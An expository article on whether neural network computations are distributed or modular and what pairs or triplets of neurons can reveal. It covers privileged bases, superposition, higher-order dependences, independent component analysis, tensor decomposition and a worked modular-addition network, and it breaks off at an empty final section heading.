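# Distributed and modular computation in neural networks, and what pairs or triplets of neurons can reveal

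## What it means for a computation to be distributed or modular

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from many copies of a simple unit, the neuron. A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Neurons form layers, and each layer takes its inputs from the one before. Training adjusts the weights until the network performs its task, without anyone assigning roles to individual neurons. A network that learns several tasks may end up with a separate group of neurons for each task, or with every neuron contributing a little to all of them.

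Explaining a trained network requires knowing which of these happened, because an explanation needs parts. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of attempts to reverse-engineer networks, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) make dividing the network into parts the first step, before describing the parts and testing the descriptions. They also conclude that the obvious candidates (neurons, layers, attention heads) are not natural divisions. Neuroscientists had met the same difficulty in brains. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, note that the activity of individual neurons is often not enough to explain how a system computes. Studying pairs and triplets is the smallest step beyond studying neurons individually.

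### Neurons, directions and subspaces

For each input, a layer of d neurons produces d numbers, called activations. Together they form a vector h, a point in a d-dimensional space with one axis per neuron. A direction in that space is a vector u of length one, and the activation along it is the dot product u·h, a weighted sum of the neurons' activations. A single neuron corresponds to the direction with one weight equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. Several directions span a subspace. For example, two non-parallel directions span a plane.

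A computation is *distributed* when many neurons each contribute a small part and none is sufficient alone. A *module* is a part of the network that one can change or remove with a large effect on one function and little effect on others. This definition leaves open what counts as a part. If different functions use different sets of neurons, the network has unit-level modularity. If they use different subspaces, it has subspace-level modularity, and then the functions may share every neuron. (Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, refine this into three nested levels.)

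A computation can be both distributed and modular, or neither. "Distributed" describes how many neurons take part in a function, and "modular" describes whether one function can fail while another keeps working. A function can therefore be both if it involves every neuron but has its own subspace, while two functions that depend on the same single neuron are neither distributed nor modular.

### Where the ideas come from

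Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, argued that complex systems tend to consist of subsystems, which have subsystems of their own. He described two ways to find these subsystems. The parts of a cell can be identified by their location, while the groups in a society can be found by charting who talks to whom and looking for clusters of dense interaction. The two methods agree in most physical systems because things that interact strongly tend to be close together, but Simon singled out nerve cells and telephone wires as exceptions. The neurons in an ordinary artificial layer have no spatial arrangement, so their subsystems can only be found from their interactions. Simon called a system with such clusters "nearly decomposable". *Chapter 8*, a set of university notes on the essay, defines this as having interactions among subsystems that are weak but not negligible.

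The philosopher Jerry Fodor brought modules into psychology in 1983. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* lists his nine features of a module, including speed, domain specificity and informational encapsulation, which means that the module works without access to most of what the rest of the mind knows. The definition above requires far less, and mainly keeps his idea that a module breaks down in a specific and characteristic way.

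Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) gave the standard account of distributed representation in *Distributed Representations*. A local representation gives each entity its own computing element, whereas a distributed one represents each entity as a pattern of activity over many elements, each of which takes part in representing many entities. They answered the objection that this conflicts with evidence for localized functions in the brain by arguing that distributed patterns occur inside localized modules, so that representations are "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". Their simplified scheme for storing the fact that chimpanzees like onions assigns the agent role to one module and the patient role to another. Each module can hold a pattern for any item, and neither has a unit dedicated to chimpanzees or onions.

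### Two signals in two neurons

The smallest example of a distributed but modular layer has two neurons. It carries two independent signals, a and b, each with mean zero and the same variance σ². The activations are

h1 = (a + b)/√2  and  h2 = (a − b)/√2.

Later layers can recover both signals exactly, since a = (h1 + h2)/√2 and b = (h1 − h2)/√2. The map from signals to neurons preserves lengths and angles because it is a rotation of the axes plus a mirror flip. The flip makes no difference here.

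*Ablation* means removing a neuron, group or direction by setting its activation to zero, to its mean, or to its value on another input. If h1 is set to zero, the formula for a returns (a − b)/2 and the formula for b returns (b − a)/2. Each estimate has an error of variance σ²/2, half the variance of the signal. The estimates are also negatives of each other, so a rise in a has the same effect downstream as an equal fall in b. Setting h2 to zero instead produces errors of the same variance in both estimates.

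Suppose we remove the direction (1, 1)/√2 instead. The activation along it is (h1 + h2)/√2, which equals a. Subtracting that component leaves h1 = b/√2 and h2 = −b/√2, so the formula for a now gives zero and the formula for b still gives b. Removing the direction (1, −1)/√2 would remove b and leave a unchanged. Saha and colleagues use the same procedure with larger networks. They transform the activations into new coordinates, set some of those coordinates to zero, and transform back.

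The pair of results is a *double dissociation*, in which removing part A harms function A and spares function B, while removing part B does the reverse. The idea comes from the study of brain damage. One result alone would be weak evidence, because the harmed function may simply be more fragile than the other. The reverse result rules out that explanation. In the example, ablating neurons gives no dissociation, while ablating directions in the same layer gives a perfect double dissociation.

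The contrast is sharper with more neurons. Suppose d neurons carry d such signals, and every signal has a weight of size 1/√d on every neuron. Zeroing one neuron then adds an error of variance σ²/d to each signal, which in a layer of 1,000 neurons is a thousandth of the signal's variance. Someone who removed the neurons one at a time would conclude that each is nearly useless and none is specialized, although the layer contains a thousand perfectly separable parts.

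This is easy because a and b are known in advance. In a trained network they aren't, so we have to look for a *functional decomposition*, which divides the computation into parts, each with a stated role, that together reproduce what the network does. A decomposition is *identifiable* if the data and assumptions allow only one, up to trivial relabelling.

### Why neurons may still be special

If directions work better than neurons here, why look at neurons? *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (Brown, Vyas and Bansal, 2023) starts from a network without nonlinearities, f(x) = W₂W₁x. Applying any rotation matrix O to the first layer and the inverse rotation to the next weights leaves the output unchanged, because W₂O⁻¹OW₁x = W₂W₁x. An individual neuron in such a network could therefore represent anything.

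A nonlinearity between the layers prevents this. If two neurons have sums of (1, −1) before the ReLU, the ReLU turns them into (1, 0). Applying the rotation from the example above first gives (0, √2), which the ReLU doesn't change, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The results differ because the ReLU acts on each coordinate separately. Coordinates that the architecture treats differently from rotated ones form a *privileged basis*. *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025) connects this with symmetry, since an elementwise function typically allows neurons to be swapped but not rotated.

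Training seems to produce representations that depend on the neuron axes. Brown and his colleagues took a convolutional network that classified small photographs with 92% accuracy, randomly rotated its first layer before the nonlinearity, froze that layer, and retrained everything after it, then repeated this layer by layer. Retraining could not undo the rotations, and accuracy fell about as much as if the frozen layers had kept random weights. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) applies the tanh function along directions other than the neuron axes, to separate the effect of the neurons from that of the nonlinearity. After training, the activations lined up with those directions and not with the neurons, so neurons are special in ordinary networks because the activation function is applied along their axes.

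It is less clear whether different networks settle on the same special coordinates. According to *Soft Matching Distance* (2023), image classifiers that start from different random weights resemble each other more in their neuron coordinates than in rotated ones. Brown and colleagues matched neurons across separately trained networks as well as possible and found that the match hardly improved with width. In all but the narrowest networks, two trained networks matched worse than two untrained ones. Both results can be true because the first uses a rotated basis as its baseline and the second uses untrained networks. Neurons would then be better than arbitrary coordinates, but they would still differ between networks.

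A network's architecture alone does not determine whether some coordinates are special, that is, whether there is a privileged basis. The residual stream of a transformer, the running vector to which every layer adds its output, is the usual example of a part that should have no privileged basis, because layers read it and write to it through linear maps. A large feature should therefore spread out, with about 1/√d of its magnitude on each of d coordinates. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested this with kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails of a distribution are, which should equal 3 if the coordinates are arbitrary. Kurtosis was far above 3 in a model with 200 million parameters, but a random rotation of the same activations brought it back to almost exactly 3. After ruling out other causes, they suspected Adam, a training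 algorithm that rescales the update of each weight separately. A follow-up, *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, found no privileged basis in a small language model trained with plain stochastic gradient descent instead.

A privileged basis also does not guarantee that anything meaningful aligns with it. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats such a basis as a minimum condition for asking what a neuron means, but adds that features (properties of the input that the network represents) often do not align with neurons.

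### Composition and superposition

"Distributed" covers at least two further arrangements. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) separates them with an example from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe, in which neurons that are either on or off must represent sixteen objects, one for each combination of four colours and four shapes. A local code uses sixteen neurons, one for each object. A compositional code uses eight, one for each colour and one for each shape, so a green square turns on the "green" and "square" neurons. A dense code uses only four neurons and gives each object its own pattern over them, since four on-off neurons have sixteen possible states.

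The compositional and dense codes both spread an object over several neurons. A later neuron can pick out everything green from the compositional code with a simple weighted sum, but mostly cannot do so from the dense code. The compositional code can also be described feature by feature, while describing the dense code requires a list of all its patterns. Olah argues that the strategies compete for the same capacity. A group of m on-off neurons can store at most m features that combine freely, because n such features need 2ⁿ states and the neurons have only 2ᵐ. If only one item ever occurs at a time, the neurons can store up to 2ᵐ items, though recovering them requires a nonlinearity.

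The dense code is the extreme case of *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by using directions that partly overlap. Milder forms become possible when features are sparse, meaning rarely active. Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When features were often active, the networks kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the others. As features became rarer, the networks stored more of them, in overlapping directions.

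Superposition limits how cleanly an ablation can remove a single feature. If three features lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, removing the direction of one also removes a quarter of the squared length of each of the other two, and rotating the plane doesn't change this. The two-neuron example avoids this problem because its signals are at right angles. Olah mentions that case as a third, "trivial" sense of distributed, a rotated version of a code that nobody would call distributed, and sets it aside because the geometry is unchanged. The rotation still matters when ablating individual neurons, because removing either neuron removes part of both signals.

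Finding that a neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things, is not enough to tell these cases apart. The Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives an example where the mixing has a purpose. A network can compute the product xy as (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4, using neurons that approximate the two squares. Those neurons respond to both x and y, yet there are only two features and no superposition. Arguably, x + y and x − y are the natural features for this computation, and the neurons only seem to mix features because we describe them in terms of x and y.

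### What "pairwise analysis" can mean

People who study neurons in pairs measure at least four different things. The two-neuron example shows how far they can diverge.

| Relation | What one measures | Result for h1 and h2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation | Whether two activations rise and fall together across inputs | Zero |
| Weight | The strength of the connection from one neuron to the other | No connection, as both sit in one layer |
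| Similarity of tuning | Whether the activity of both depends on the same inputs or tasks | Equal shares: each owes half its variance to a and half to b |
| Joint ablation | Whether removing both does more or less damage than the two separate removals added together | No difference: σ² against σ²/2 + σ²/2 for each signal |

The neurons look similar in their tuning but unrelated when measured by correlation or joint ablation. Neither result would reveal that the layer holds two separable signals, or which directions carry them. A claim that two neurons "belong together" therefore needs to specify the relation it is based on.

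The number of pairs examined also matters. An isolated pair or triplet analysis draws a conclusion from two or three neurons without combining it with results from the rest of the population. In Simon's chart, an isolated pair is like knowing that two particular people talk. The groups appear only when someone fills in the whole chart, and a group can be obvious there even if no single entry in it is remarkable. A layer of 1,000 neurons has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triplets. Even a complete table of pairs may not fully describe the population, because neurons can have *higher-order interactions*, which are dependences among several neurons that can't be built from dependences among fewer.

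## What pairs and triplets of neurons can and cannot determine in theory

Two or three neurons can look unrelated even when their population is tightly organised. One cause is a higher-order interaction, which may stay hidden even when every pair and triplet is measured. Another is a signal spread across so many neurons that any two or three carry almost none of it. Measuring every pair can recover a signal spread this way, so distinguishing the two causes is important.

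### Dependences that no pair or triplet shows

A dependence that does not appear in any pair of variables requires at least three variables. Let x1 and x2 be independent fair bits, each 0 or 1 with probability one half, and let x3 = x1 XOR x2, which is 1 when exactly one of the two is 1. *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* (2026) uses this example to show that variables can be dependent even when every pair is independent. Observing only x1 leaves x3 equally likely to be 0 or 1, because x2 could be either, and the same holds for every other pair. Each pair therefore has zero mutual information (the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other), even though any two of the variables determine the third.

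One more bit hides the dependence from triplets as well. Let x1, x2 and x3 be independent fair bits and let

x4 = x1 XOR x2 XOR x3,

which is 1 when an odd number of the three are 1. The triplet x1, x2, x3 is independent by construction. In a triplet such as x1, x2, x4, the missing bit x3 acts as a fair coin that either flips x4 or leaves it alone, so all eight combinations are equally likely. The four bits together, however, take only 8 of the 16 possible patterns, the ones with an even number of 1s. The same construction works at any size: take n − 1 fair bits and add their parity. Any n − 1 of the resulting n bits are independent, but all n together are not.

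Three populations of four on-off neurons can have identical tables of pairs and triplets even though the number of active neurons is always even in the first, always odd in the second, and the neurons in the third are independent. No method that uses only those tables can tell the three apart. In *Network information and connected correlations*, Schneidman, Still and colleagues measure the dependence that such tables miss by subtracting the actual entropy of N variables from the largest entropy that the distributions of all groups of N − 1 variables allow. In this example, the triplets allow 4 bits of entropy and the even population has 3, so 1 bit of dependence belongs to the four neurons as a group.

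Graphs have the same limitation. Battiston, Cencetti and colleagues (2020), in *Networks beyond pairwise interactions*, consider five nodes with one three-way interaction, a-b-c, and three pairwise ones, a-d, d-c and c-e. Drawing this as an ordinary graph replaces the three-way interaction with the links a-b, b-c and c-a. The nodes a, c and d are then also linked in all three ways, and nobody looking at the graph can tell whether they interact as a group. (Removal experiments have a version of the problem too: a function with four interchangeable copies survives the loss of any three.)

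In small groups, pairwise correlations can reveal a parity if its bits are not 1 exactly half the time. If x1, x2 and x3 are each 1 on 30% of inputs instead of 50%, x1 and their parity, x4, have a correlation of about 0.15, which is easy to measure. If neurons in a real network are silent on most inputs, pairwise statistics would therefore contain some evidence of a four-way parity. This evidence weakens quickly as the group grows. With nine such bits, the correlation between any one of them and their parity is only 0.0006.

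*Statistical Dark Matter* (2026) argues that hidden structure is normal in large systems. It uses the O-information, a single number introduced in *Quantifying High-order Interdependencies via Multivariate Extensions of the Mutual Information* (2019) to compare redundancy (several variables carrying the same information) with synergy (information that only a combination carries). The O-information is positive when redundancy dominates and negative when synergy does. According to *Hyperharmonic analysis for the study of high-order information-theoretic signals* (2020), copies of one bit give the highest value and XOR-like distributions the lowest. For n fair bits, these extremes are n − 2 and −(n − 2). When *Statistical Dark Matter* assigns random probabilities to all 2ⁿ patterns of n bits, the average O-information falls without limit as n grows, and typical draws show the same decline.

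That is weak evidence about trained networks, because assigning every pattern its own random probability removes the structure one would expect in a layer, where all neurons compute weighted sums of the same inputs. The result does show that one can't assume higher-order interactions are absent without an argument.

Even when three neurons are analyzed jointly, a single summary number may not be enough. *Heterophily as a generative mechanism for self-organized synergistic interdependencies* (2026) points out that an O-information near zero can mean either that redundancy and synergy are both absent or that both are strong and cancel. For example, three neurons with four activity levels each could encode (r, p), (r, q) and (r, p XOR q), where r, p and q are independent fair bits. All three neurons carry r, which is redundant, and their second bits form an XOR, which is synergistic, so the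 two cancel and the O-information is exactly zero.

One could instead report redundancy and synergy separately, but researchers dispute their definitions. *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* explains that the standard framework has three equations for four unknowns, so researchers must add a constraint, and that the many proposed constraints give conflicting results on concrete systems.

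### Signals spread too thinly

Suppose 1,000 neurons all carry a faint copy of one signal s:

xi = 0.1·s + noise,

where s and the noise both have variance 1 and the noise is independent from neuron to neuron. Write a for the coefficient 0.1. Any two neurons have covariance a² = 0.01 and each has variance 1 + a² = 1.01, so they correlate at about 0.01.

How well can a linear readout, a weighted sum of N of these neurons, estimate s? Scale the weights so that they add up to 1. The readout then equals a·s plus noise whose variance is the sum of the squared weights, and that sum is smallest when all the weights equal 1/N. The best readout is therefore the plain average, with variance a² from the signal and 1/N from the noise. The share of the variance of s that it explains is

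R² = a² / (a² + 1/N) = Na² / (1 + Na²).

This means two neurons explain 2% of s, three explain 3%, and all 1,000 explain 91%. Explaining half of s takes 100 neurons. Searching for a better pair or triplet doesn't help, because they are all alike.

A weak correlation between a single pair of neurons is also hard to measure. The standard error of a correlation estimated from T inputs is about 1/√T, so a correlation of 0.01 reaches two standard errors only with 40,000 inputs. Even then, a researcher would probably not think such a small correlation worth reporting.

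The full table of pairwise correlations identifies s, even though none of its entries differs detectably from zero. Every pair of neurons has the same small positive covariance, and these covariances add up. The variance of the activity is 1 + Na² = 11 along the direction that weights all neurons equally, and 1 along every direction perpendicular to it. Even 1,000 inputs are enough to find the equal-weight direction. The standard error of each correlation is then about 0.03, three times the correlation itself, but random matrix theory predicts that noise alone would produce no direction with a variance much above 4. *Weak pairwise correlations imply strongly correlated network states in a neural population* reports that weak pairwise correlations and strong collective behaviour also occur together in real neurons.

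Data from an isolated pair also can't show whether the two neurons are directly connected, however strongly they correlate. *Searching for collective behavior in a network of real neurons* (2013) notes that in a highly interconnected network, most of the correlation between two neurons comes from the many indirect paths through other neurons. If neuron A drives B and B drives C, then A and C correlate even without a connection between them. One can subtract from A and C whatever B predicts and see whether any correlation remains, but this requires data on all three neurons.

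### What the full table of pairs leaves open

If a population is jointly Gaussian, meaning that every weighted sum of the neurons' activities follows a bell curve, then the means and pairwise covariances determine the probability of every activity pattern, and triplets and larger groups add no further information.

This holds even for Gaussian neurons that carry some information only in combination. Let x1 and x2 be independent with variance 1, and let x3 = x1 + x2. Either x1 or x2 alone explains half the variance of x3, and the two together explain all of it, so the system is synergistic. We can calculate that synergy from the three pairwise covariances. *Statistical Dark Matter* finds that synergy also dominates most Gaussian systems with random covariances. In those systems too, the pairwise covariances capture all the dependence between neurons. A negative O-information, which indicates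 that synergy dominates, therefore does not prove that pairs are insufficient.

Even a complete description of the activity doesn't identify the signals that make it up. Suppose the activations are a linear mixture x = As, where s is a list of underlying signals and each column of the matrix A gives the direction along which one signal enters the layer. If the signals are uncorrelated with variance 1, the covariance table of x is AAᵀ. For any rotation Q, replacing A with AQ and s with Qᵀs leaves the activations and their covariance table unchanged, because QQᵀ is the identity, and the new signals are also uncorrelated. *Cumulant Tensors in Partitioned Independent Component Analysis* (Garrote-López and Stephenson, 2024) states that the covariance determines A only up to an orthogonal matrix, meaning a rotation that may include a mirror flip.

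We can find the size of the gap by counting. For d neurons, A has d² unknown entries, but the covariance table has only d(d + 1)/2 distinct numbers. The difference, d(d − 1)/2, is the number of angles needed to specify a rotation in d dimensions.

Principal component analysis (PCA) gives one answer by finding perpendicular directions in order of decreasing variance. That worked for the thinly spread signal because only one direction stood out. If two shared signals have equal strength, the table determines only the plane containing their directions, and any pair of perpendicular axes in that plane fits equally well. If their strengths differ, PCA finds them only when their directions are perpendicular.

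When the signals are Gaussian, more activity data cannot identify them, because rotating a set of independent Gaussian signals of equal variance produces another set of independent Gaussian signals. For example, if a and b in Section 1 are Gaussian, the neurons h1 = (a + b)/√2 and h2 = (a − b)/√2 are also independent Gaussian signals, so treating h1 and h2 as the true signals describes the activity as well as treating a and b that way. Only the later layers that read out a and b could give a reason to prefer one description.

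### Independent signals that are not Gaussian

Now let a and b each be +1 or −1 with equal probability. The two neurons then have four possible states, (√2, 0), (0, √2), (0, −√2) and (−√2, 0), so exactly one of them is silent on every input. The usual statistics do not detect this strong dependence. The correlation is zero because the product h1h2 is always zero, and all third moments (averages of products of three activations, such as h1²h2 or h1³) are zero because the signals are symmetric. The dependence first appears at fourth order, where the average of h1²h2² is 0. For independent neurons it would be 1, the product of the two variances.

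The order of a statistic can therefore differ from the number of neurons it involves. This dependence is fourth-order but involves only two neurons, and computing the pair's mutual information instead of its correlation would give a full bit.

The fourth-order statistics also show which coordinates are the right ones. Take the weighted sum u = cos θ·a + sin θ·b, which has variance 1 for every angle θ, and compute its kurtosis minus 3, also known as its fourth cumulant. A Gaussian signal would give 0 at every angle. Here the result is

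−2(cos⁴ θ + sin⁴ θ),

which equals −2 when u is a or b alone and −1 when u is an equal mixture, as h1 and h2 are. Searching for the angles with the most extreme value recovers a and b, apart from their order and signs.

This is a small instance of independent component analysis (ICA). Comon (1994), in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, presents it as an extension of PCA, which can impose independence only up to second order. Most methods begin by "whitening" the data, that is, stretching and squeezing them until all directions have variance 1 and no two coordinates correlate. Only a rotation, possibly with a flip, then remains unknown. Garrote-López and Stephenson give the theorem that settles it. Suppose the underlying signals are mutually independent and at most one of them is Gaussian. Then three statements about a candidate set of whitened coordinates are equivalent:

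- every pair of coordinates is independent;
- all the coordinates are mutually independent;
- the coordinates are the original signals, up to order and sign.

Independence of all pairs is enough here, despite the parity example, because the theorem assumes an invertible linear mixture of independent signals, and four bits with a fixed parity are not such a mixture of four signals. Within this class of mixtures, if every pair is independent, there can be no hidden four-way dependence. The search can also be done two coordinates at a time. Zarzoso and Comon maximise their criterion with a Jacobi-type iteration, which rotates one pair of coordinates at a time and goes through all the pairs to reach the answer.

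The guarantee assumes that the signals mix linearly, that there are no more signals than neurons, and that the signals are independent. Trained networks fit most of these assumptions poorly. For example, features of real inputs often occur together, as fur and whiskers do in photographs. *Beyond independent component analysis* (Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik, 2025) shows that independence can be replaced by a weaker condition, that knowing one signal never changes the expected value of another, provided the signals are "sufficiently general". Two signals can then be large on the same inputs as long as their signs remain unpredictable. No weaker condition of this kind works, because dropping the requirement for even one pair of signals makes the mixing matrix unidentifiable in general. Features that are never negative and tend to be active together violate even this condition, because one being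 active raises the expected value of the other.

The ±1 signals show why "sufficiently general" matters. The expected value of h1 is zero whatever the value of h2, and the reverse also holds. The neurons therefore meet the relaxed condition as well as a and b do, and only requiring full independence rules them out. The relaxed condition fails here because the signals don't meet Ribot and colleagues' criterion for fourth-order data, which requires all the signals to have different fourth cumulants. Both signals have a fourth cumulant of −2.

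Superposition violates the requirement that there be no more signals than neurons. *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (2024) proves that second- and fourth-order statistics can still determine the mixing matrix if the number and arrangement of the signals' directions meet certain conditions. Knowing the directions is not enough to determine the signals, however, because a layer with d activations gives only d equations for more than d unknowns.

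An ICA algorithm will return a set of directions even if the assumptions fail. The user can at least check whether the recovered signals are independent. If they are not, the layer was not an invertible mixture of independent signals.

### When third moments are enough

Third moments were useless for the ±1 signals only because those signals are symmetric. Features in networks are often sparse, and a signal that is usually near zero and occasionally large is skewed. Let a and b be independent, each equal to 2 on a fifth of inputs and −1/2 on the rest. Each has mean 0, variance 1 and third moment 1.5.

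The neurons h1 and h2 are again uncorrelated. Their third moments form a 2 × 2 × 2 array whose entry T(i, j, k) is the average of hi·hj·hk. The averages of h1³ and h1h2² are both 1.06, and those of h1²h2 and h2³ are zero. Fixing the last index at 2 leaves a 2 × 2 matrix with 0 on the diagonal and 1.06 elsewhere. Its eigenvectors, the directions that the matrix stretches without turning, are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, which are the directions of a and b.

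A third index removes the rotational freedom in larger layers too. When independent signals mix linearly, every slice of the array is a weighted sum over the same signal directions, with different weights in different slices. One such matrix has many possible decompositions. Vijayaraghavan (2020), in *Efficient Tensor Decomposition*, calls this the rotation problem of matrix methods and explains how two slices, or two random combinations of slices, overcome it. Let U be a square matrix with the signal directions as its columns. The two combinations are

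M = UDUᵀ  and  M′ = UD′Uᵀ,

where D and D′ are diagonal matrices of weights. Multiplying M by the inverse of M′ cancels the Uᵀ and gives U(DD′⁻¹)U⁻¹. The eigenvectors of this product are the columns of U, and they are unique up to scale if the ratios of the weights are all different. The method, which Harshman published in 1970 and credited to Jennrich, requires the directions to be linearly independent, so that none is a weighted sum of the others.

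*Tensor Decompositions for Learning Latent Variable Models* (Anandkumar, Ge and colleagues, 2012) showed that many statistical models with hidden causes have moments of this form. Its simplest example is a collection of documents with one topic each, where each topic has its own word frequencies. The table of word pairs determines the topics only up to a rotation. Together, the tables of word pairs and triplets determine every topic's word frequencies and how common the topic is, as long as the topics' frequency lists are linearly independent. No single triplet of words could do this, because "bank", "rate" and "flow" could often occur together in a topic about finance, one about rivers, or several others.

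A theorem by Kruskal from 1977 covers some cases with more signals than neurons. Rhodes (2009), in *A concise proof of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition*, defines the Kruskal rank of a matrix as the largest number j such that every set of j columns is linearly independent. If an array is a sum of r terms, and the three matrices that hold the terms' directions along its three indices have Kruskal ranks k1, k2 and k3, then the decomposition is unique up to order and scale whenever

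k1 + k2 + k3 ≥ 2r + 2.

For third moments, all three matrices contain the same directions. In a layer of d neurons with at least d signals in general position, each matrix has Kruskal rank d, so Kruskal's condition allows up to 3d/2 − 1 signals. A layer of 4,096 neurons could therefore have 6,143 identifiable directions, about 1.5 times its number of neurons.

That covers only mild superposition. Three features at 120 degrees in a plane, the arrangement from section 1, have r = 3 and Kruskal ranks of 2, which sum to 6, less than the required 8. Their decomposition is ambiguous, because the third moments of two neurons comprise only four distinct numbers, while three arbitrary directions with their strengths have six unknowns. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, as Rhodes notes, and *A generalization of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* (2021) proves uniqueness for some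 arrays that don't meet it.

In models of biological neurons, whether triplets matter also depends on symmetry, in this case that of the stimulus distribution. Zylberberg and Shea-Brown (2012), in *Input nonlinearities can shape beyond-pairwise correlations*, modelled ten on-off neurons with adjustable interactions among pairs and triplets, and tuned the interactions so that the neurons conveyed as much information as possible about a stimulus. The best strength for the triplet interaction was zero when the stimuli were Gaussian, and therefore symmetric. For brightness values from natural images, which are skewed, triplet interactions raised the information by 5 to 10% over the best model with only pairwise interactions.

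### The cost of larger groups

The following table shows counts for a layer of 4,096 neurons, a common width in language models. Memory is calculated at four bytes per number. The last column is the number of entries that would exceed five standard errors by chance if all the neurons were independent and the estimates followed a bell curve.

| Group size | Number of groups | Memory | Chance findings |
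| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 8.4 million | 34 megabytes | about 5 |
| 3 | 11.4 billion | 46 gigabytes | about 6,600 |
| 4 | 11.7 trillion | 47 terabytes | about 6.7 million |

Scanning all triplets and reporting the most striking ones will therefore turn up thousands in pure noise, even with a threshold that would be strict for a single test. Real effects are also smaller for triplets than for pairs. If the thinly spread signal s has a third moment of 1.5, the third moment of three different neurons is 0.1³ × 1.5 = 0.0015. Detecting it at two standard errors takes about 1.8 million inputs, compared with 40,000 for a pair.

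Using the full array does not require computing or storing 11.4 billion numbers. Anandkumar and colleagues analyse the tensor power method, which works on whitened data. It starts from a random direction u, averages the activation vectors x over all inputs with weights (u·x)², rescales the result to length one, and repeats with the result as the new u. Suppose two signals have equal strength and u starts with components of 0.8 and 0.6 along them. The matrix version, which PCA uses, would keep the ratio of these components at 0.75. The tensor version squares the ratio at each step, giving 0.56, 0.32, 0.10 and 0.01, so u converges to the first signal. The procedure then subtracts that signal's contribution and looks for the next.

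Estimates from limited data contain errors, but Anandkumar and colleagues prove that the method still recovers all k directions approximately when the overall error in the array is below a constant times the weakest signal's strength divided by k. The allowed error shrinks as k grows, so this guarantee requires very accurate moments for a layer with thousands of signals. Vijayaraghavan notes that decomposing an arbitrary array is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm is likely to exist for the worst cases, but this difficulty does not arise when the directions are linearly independent.

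An isolated triplet yields one small number, which many combinations of signals could produce. The full third-order array contains billions of such numbers, and a few thousand directions have to account for all of them at once, which can leave only one solution. The array also makes faint signals measurable. Along the direction that weights all 1,000 neurons equally, the thinly spread signal gives the activity a skewness of 1.3, which a few hundred inputs are enough to detect. The uniqueness theorems apply to the full array, under the assumptions above, and don't support a conclusion drawn from one triplet, however carefully it was measured.

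## Networks whose algorithm has been worked out, and one that resisted

Theory shows what pairs and triplets of neurons can determine when its assumptions hold. A more direct test is to take a trained network whose algorithm is already known and ask what two or three of its neurons would have revealed. The most thoroughly studied case is modular addition, which means adding two whole numbers a and b, each between 0 and m − 1, and taking the remainder after division by m. With m = 12 this is clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 = 2.

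In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) credit Nanda and colleagues (2023) with working out how a small transformer does modular addition, except for the layer of neurons that performs the nonlinear step. In *Grokking modular arithmetic*, Gromov (2023) gave a complete solution for a simpler network, which has one hidden layer of neurons that square their input instead of applying a ReLU. (Grokking is a sudden rise in accuracy on new examples, long after a network has fitted its training examples.)

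### One neuron in the addition network

Each possible value of a has its own input line, and so does each value of b. A neuron therefore has one list of m weights for a and another for b. In Gromov's solution both lists are cosine waves. The weight for the value a is cos(wa + p) and the weight for b is cos(wb + q), where w = 2πk/m for some whole number k. The number k is the neuron's frequency, and the phases p and q set where its two waves start. The activation is

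(cos(wa + p) + cos(wb + q))².

The output layer computes a score for every candidate answer c, and the network picks the candidate with the highest score. Our neuron adds its activation times cos(wc + p + q) to the score of c.

Multiplying out the square gives

1 + ½cos(2wa + 2p) + ½cos(2wb + 2q) + cos(w(a + b) + p + q) + cos(w(a − b) + p − q).

Only the fourth term depends on a + b. Multiplying it by the output weight, with the rule cos x · cos y = ½cos(x − y) + ½cos(x + y), turns it into

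½cos(w(a + b − c)) + ½cos(w(a + b + c) + 2p + 2q).

The first half is what the network needs. The phases have dropped out of it, and it peaks when c is the correct answer. Everything else is interference:

- cos(wc + p + q), which favours certain answers whatever the input;
- ½cos(w(a + b + c) + 2p + 2q);
- ½cos(w(a − b + c) + 2p) and ½cos(w(a − b − c) − 2q);
- ¼cos(w(2a − c) + p − q) and ¼cos(w(2a + c) + 3p + q);
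- ¼cos(w(2b − c) − p + q) and ¼cos(w(2b + c) + p + 3q).

A cosine of amplitude A has variance A²/2 across all combinations of a, b and c. The wanted term therefore has variance 1/8 and the eight interference terms have variance 1 in total, so the wanted term accounts for only a ninth of the variance in this neuron's contribution to the output.

### How nine neurons cancel the interference

A group of nine neurons with the same frequency can have one neuron for each way of choosing p and q from 0, 2π/3 and 4π/3. Three equal cosines spaced a third of a cycle apart add up to zero, because three arrows of equal length pointing 120 degrees apart cancel.

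Every interference term contains a phase of the form jp + lq with whole numbers j and l. Adding up over the three values of p gives zero unless j is a multiple of 3, and adding up over q gives zero unless l is. The pairs (j, l) in the list above are (1, 1), (2, 2), (2, 0), (0, −2), (1, −1), (3, 1), (−1, 1) and (1, 3). In none of them are both numbers multiples of 3 (zero counts as one), so all eight terms vanish. The wanted term has no phase, and its nine copies add up to

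(9/2)·cos(w(a + b − c)).

This holds exactly, for every a, b and c.

With one frequency, the correct answer scores only slightly higher than the best wrong answer, which gets 99.4% of the correct answer's score when m = 59. Networks therefore use several frequencies, which rank the wrong answers differently. If all 29 possible frequencies contribute equally, the correct answer scores 29 and every other answer scores −½.

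### What two or three of the nine would reveal

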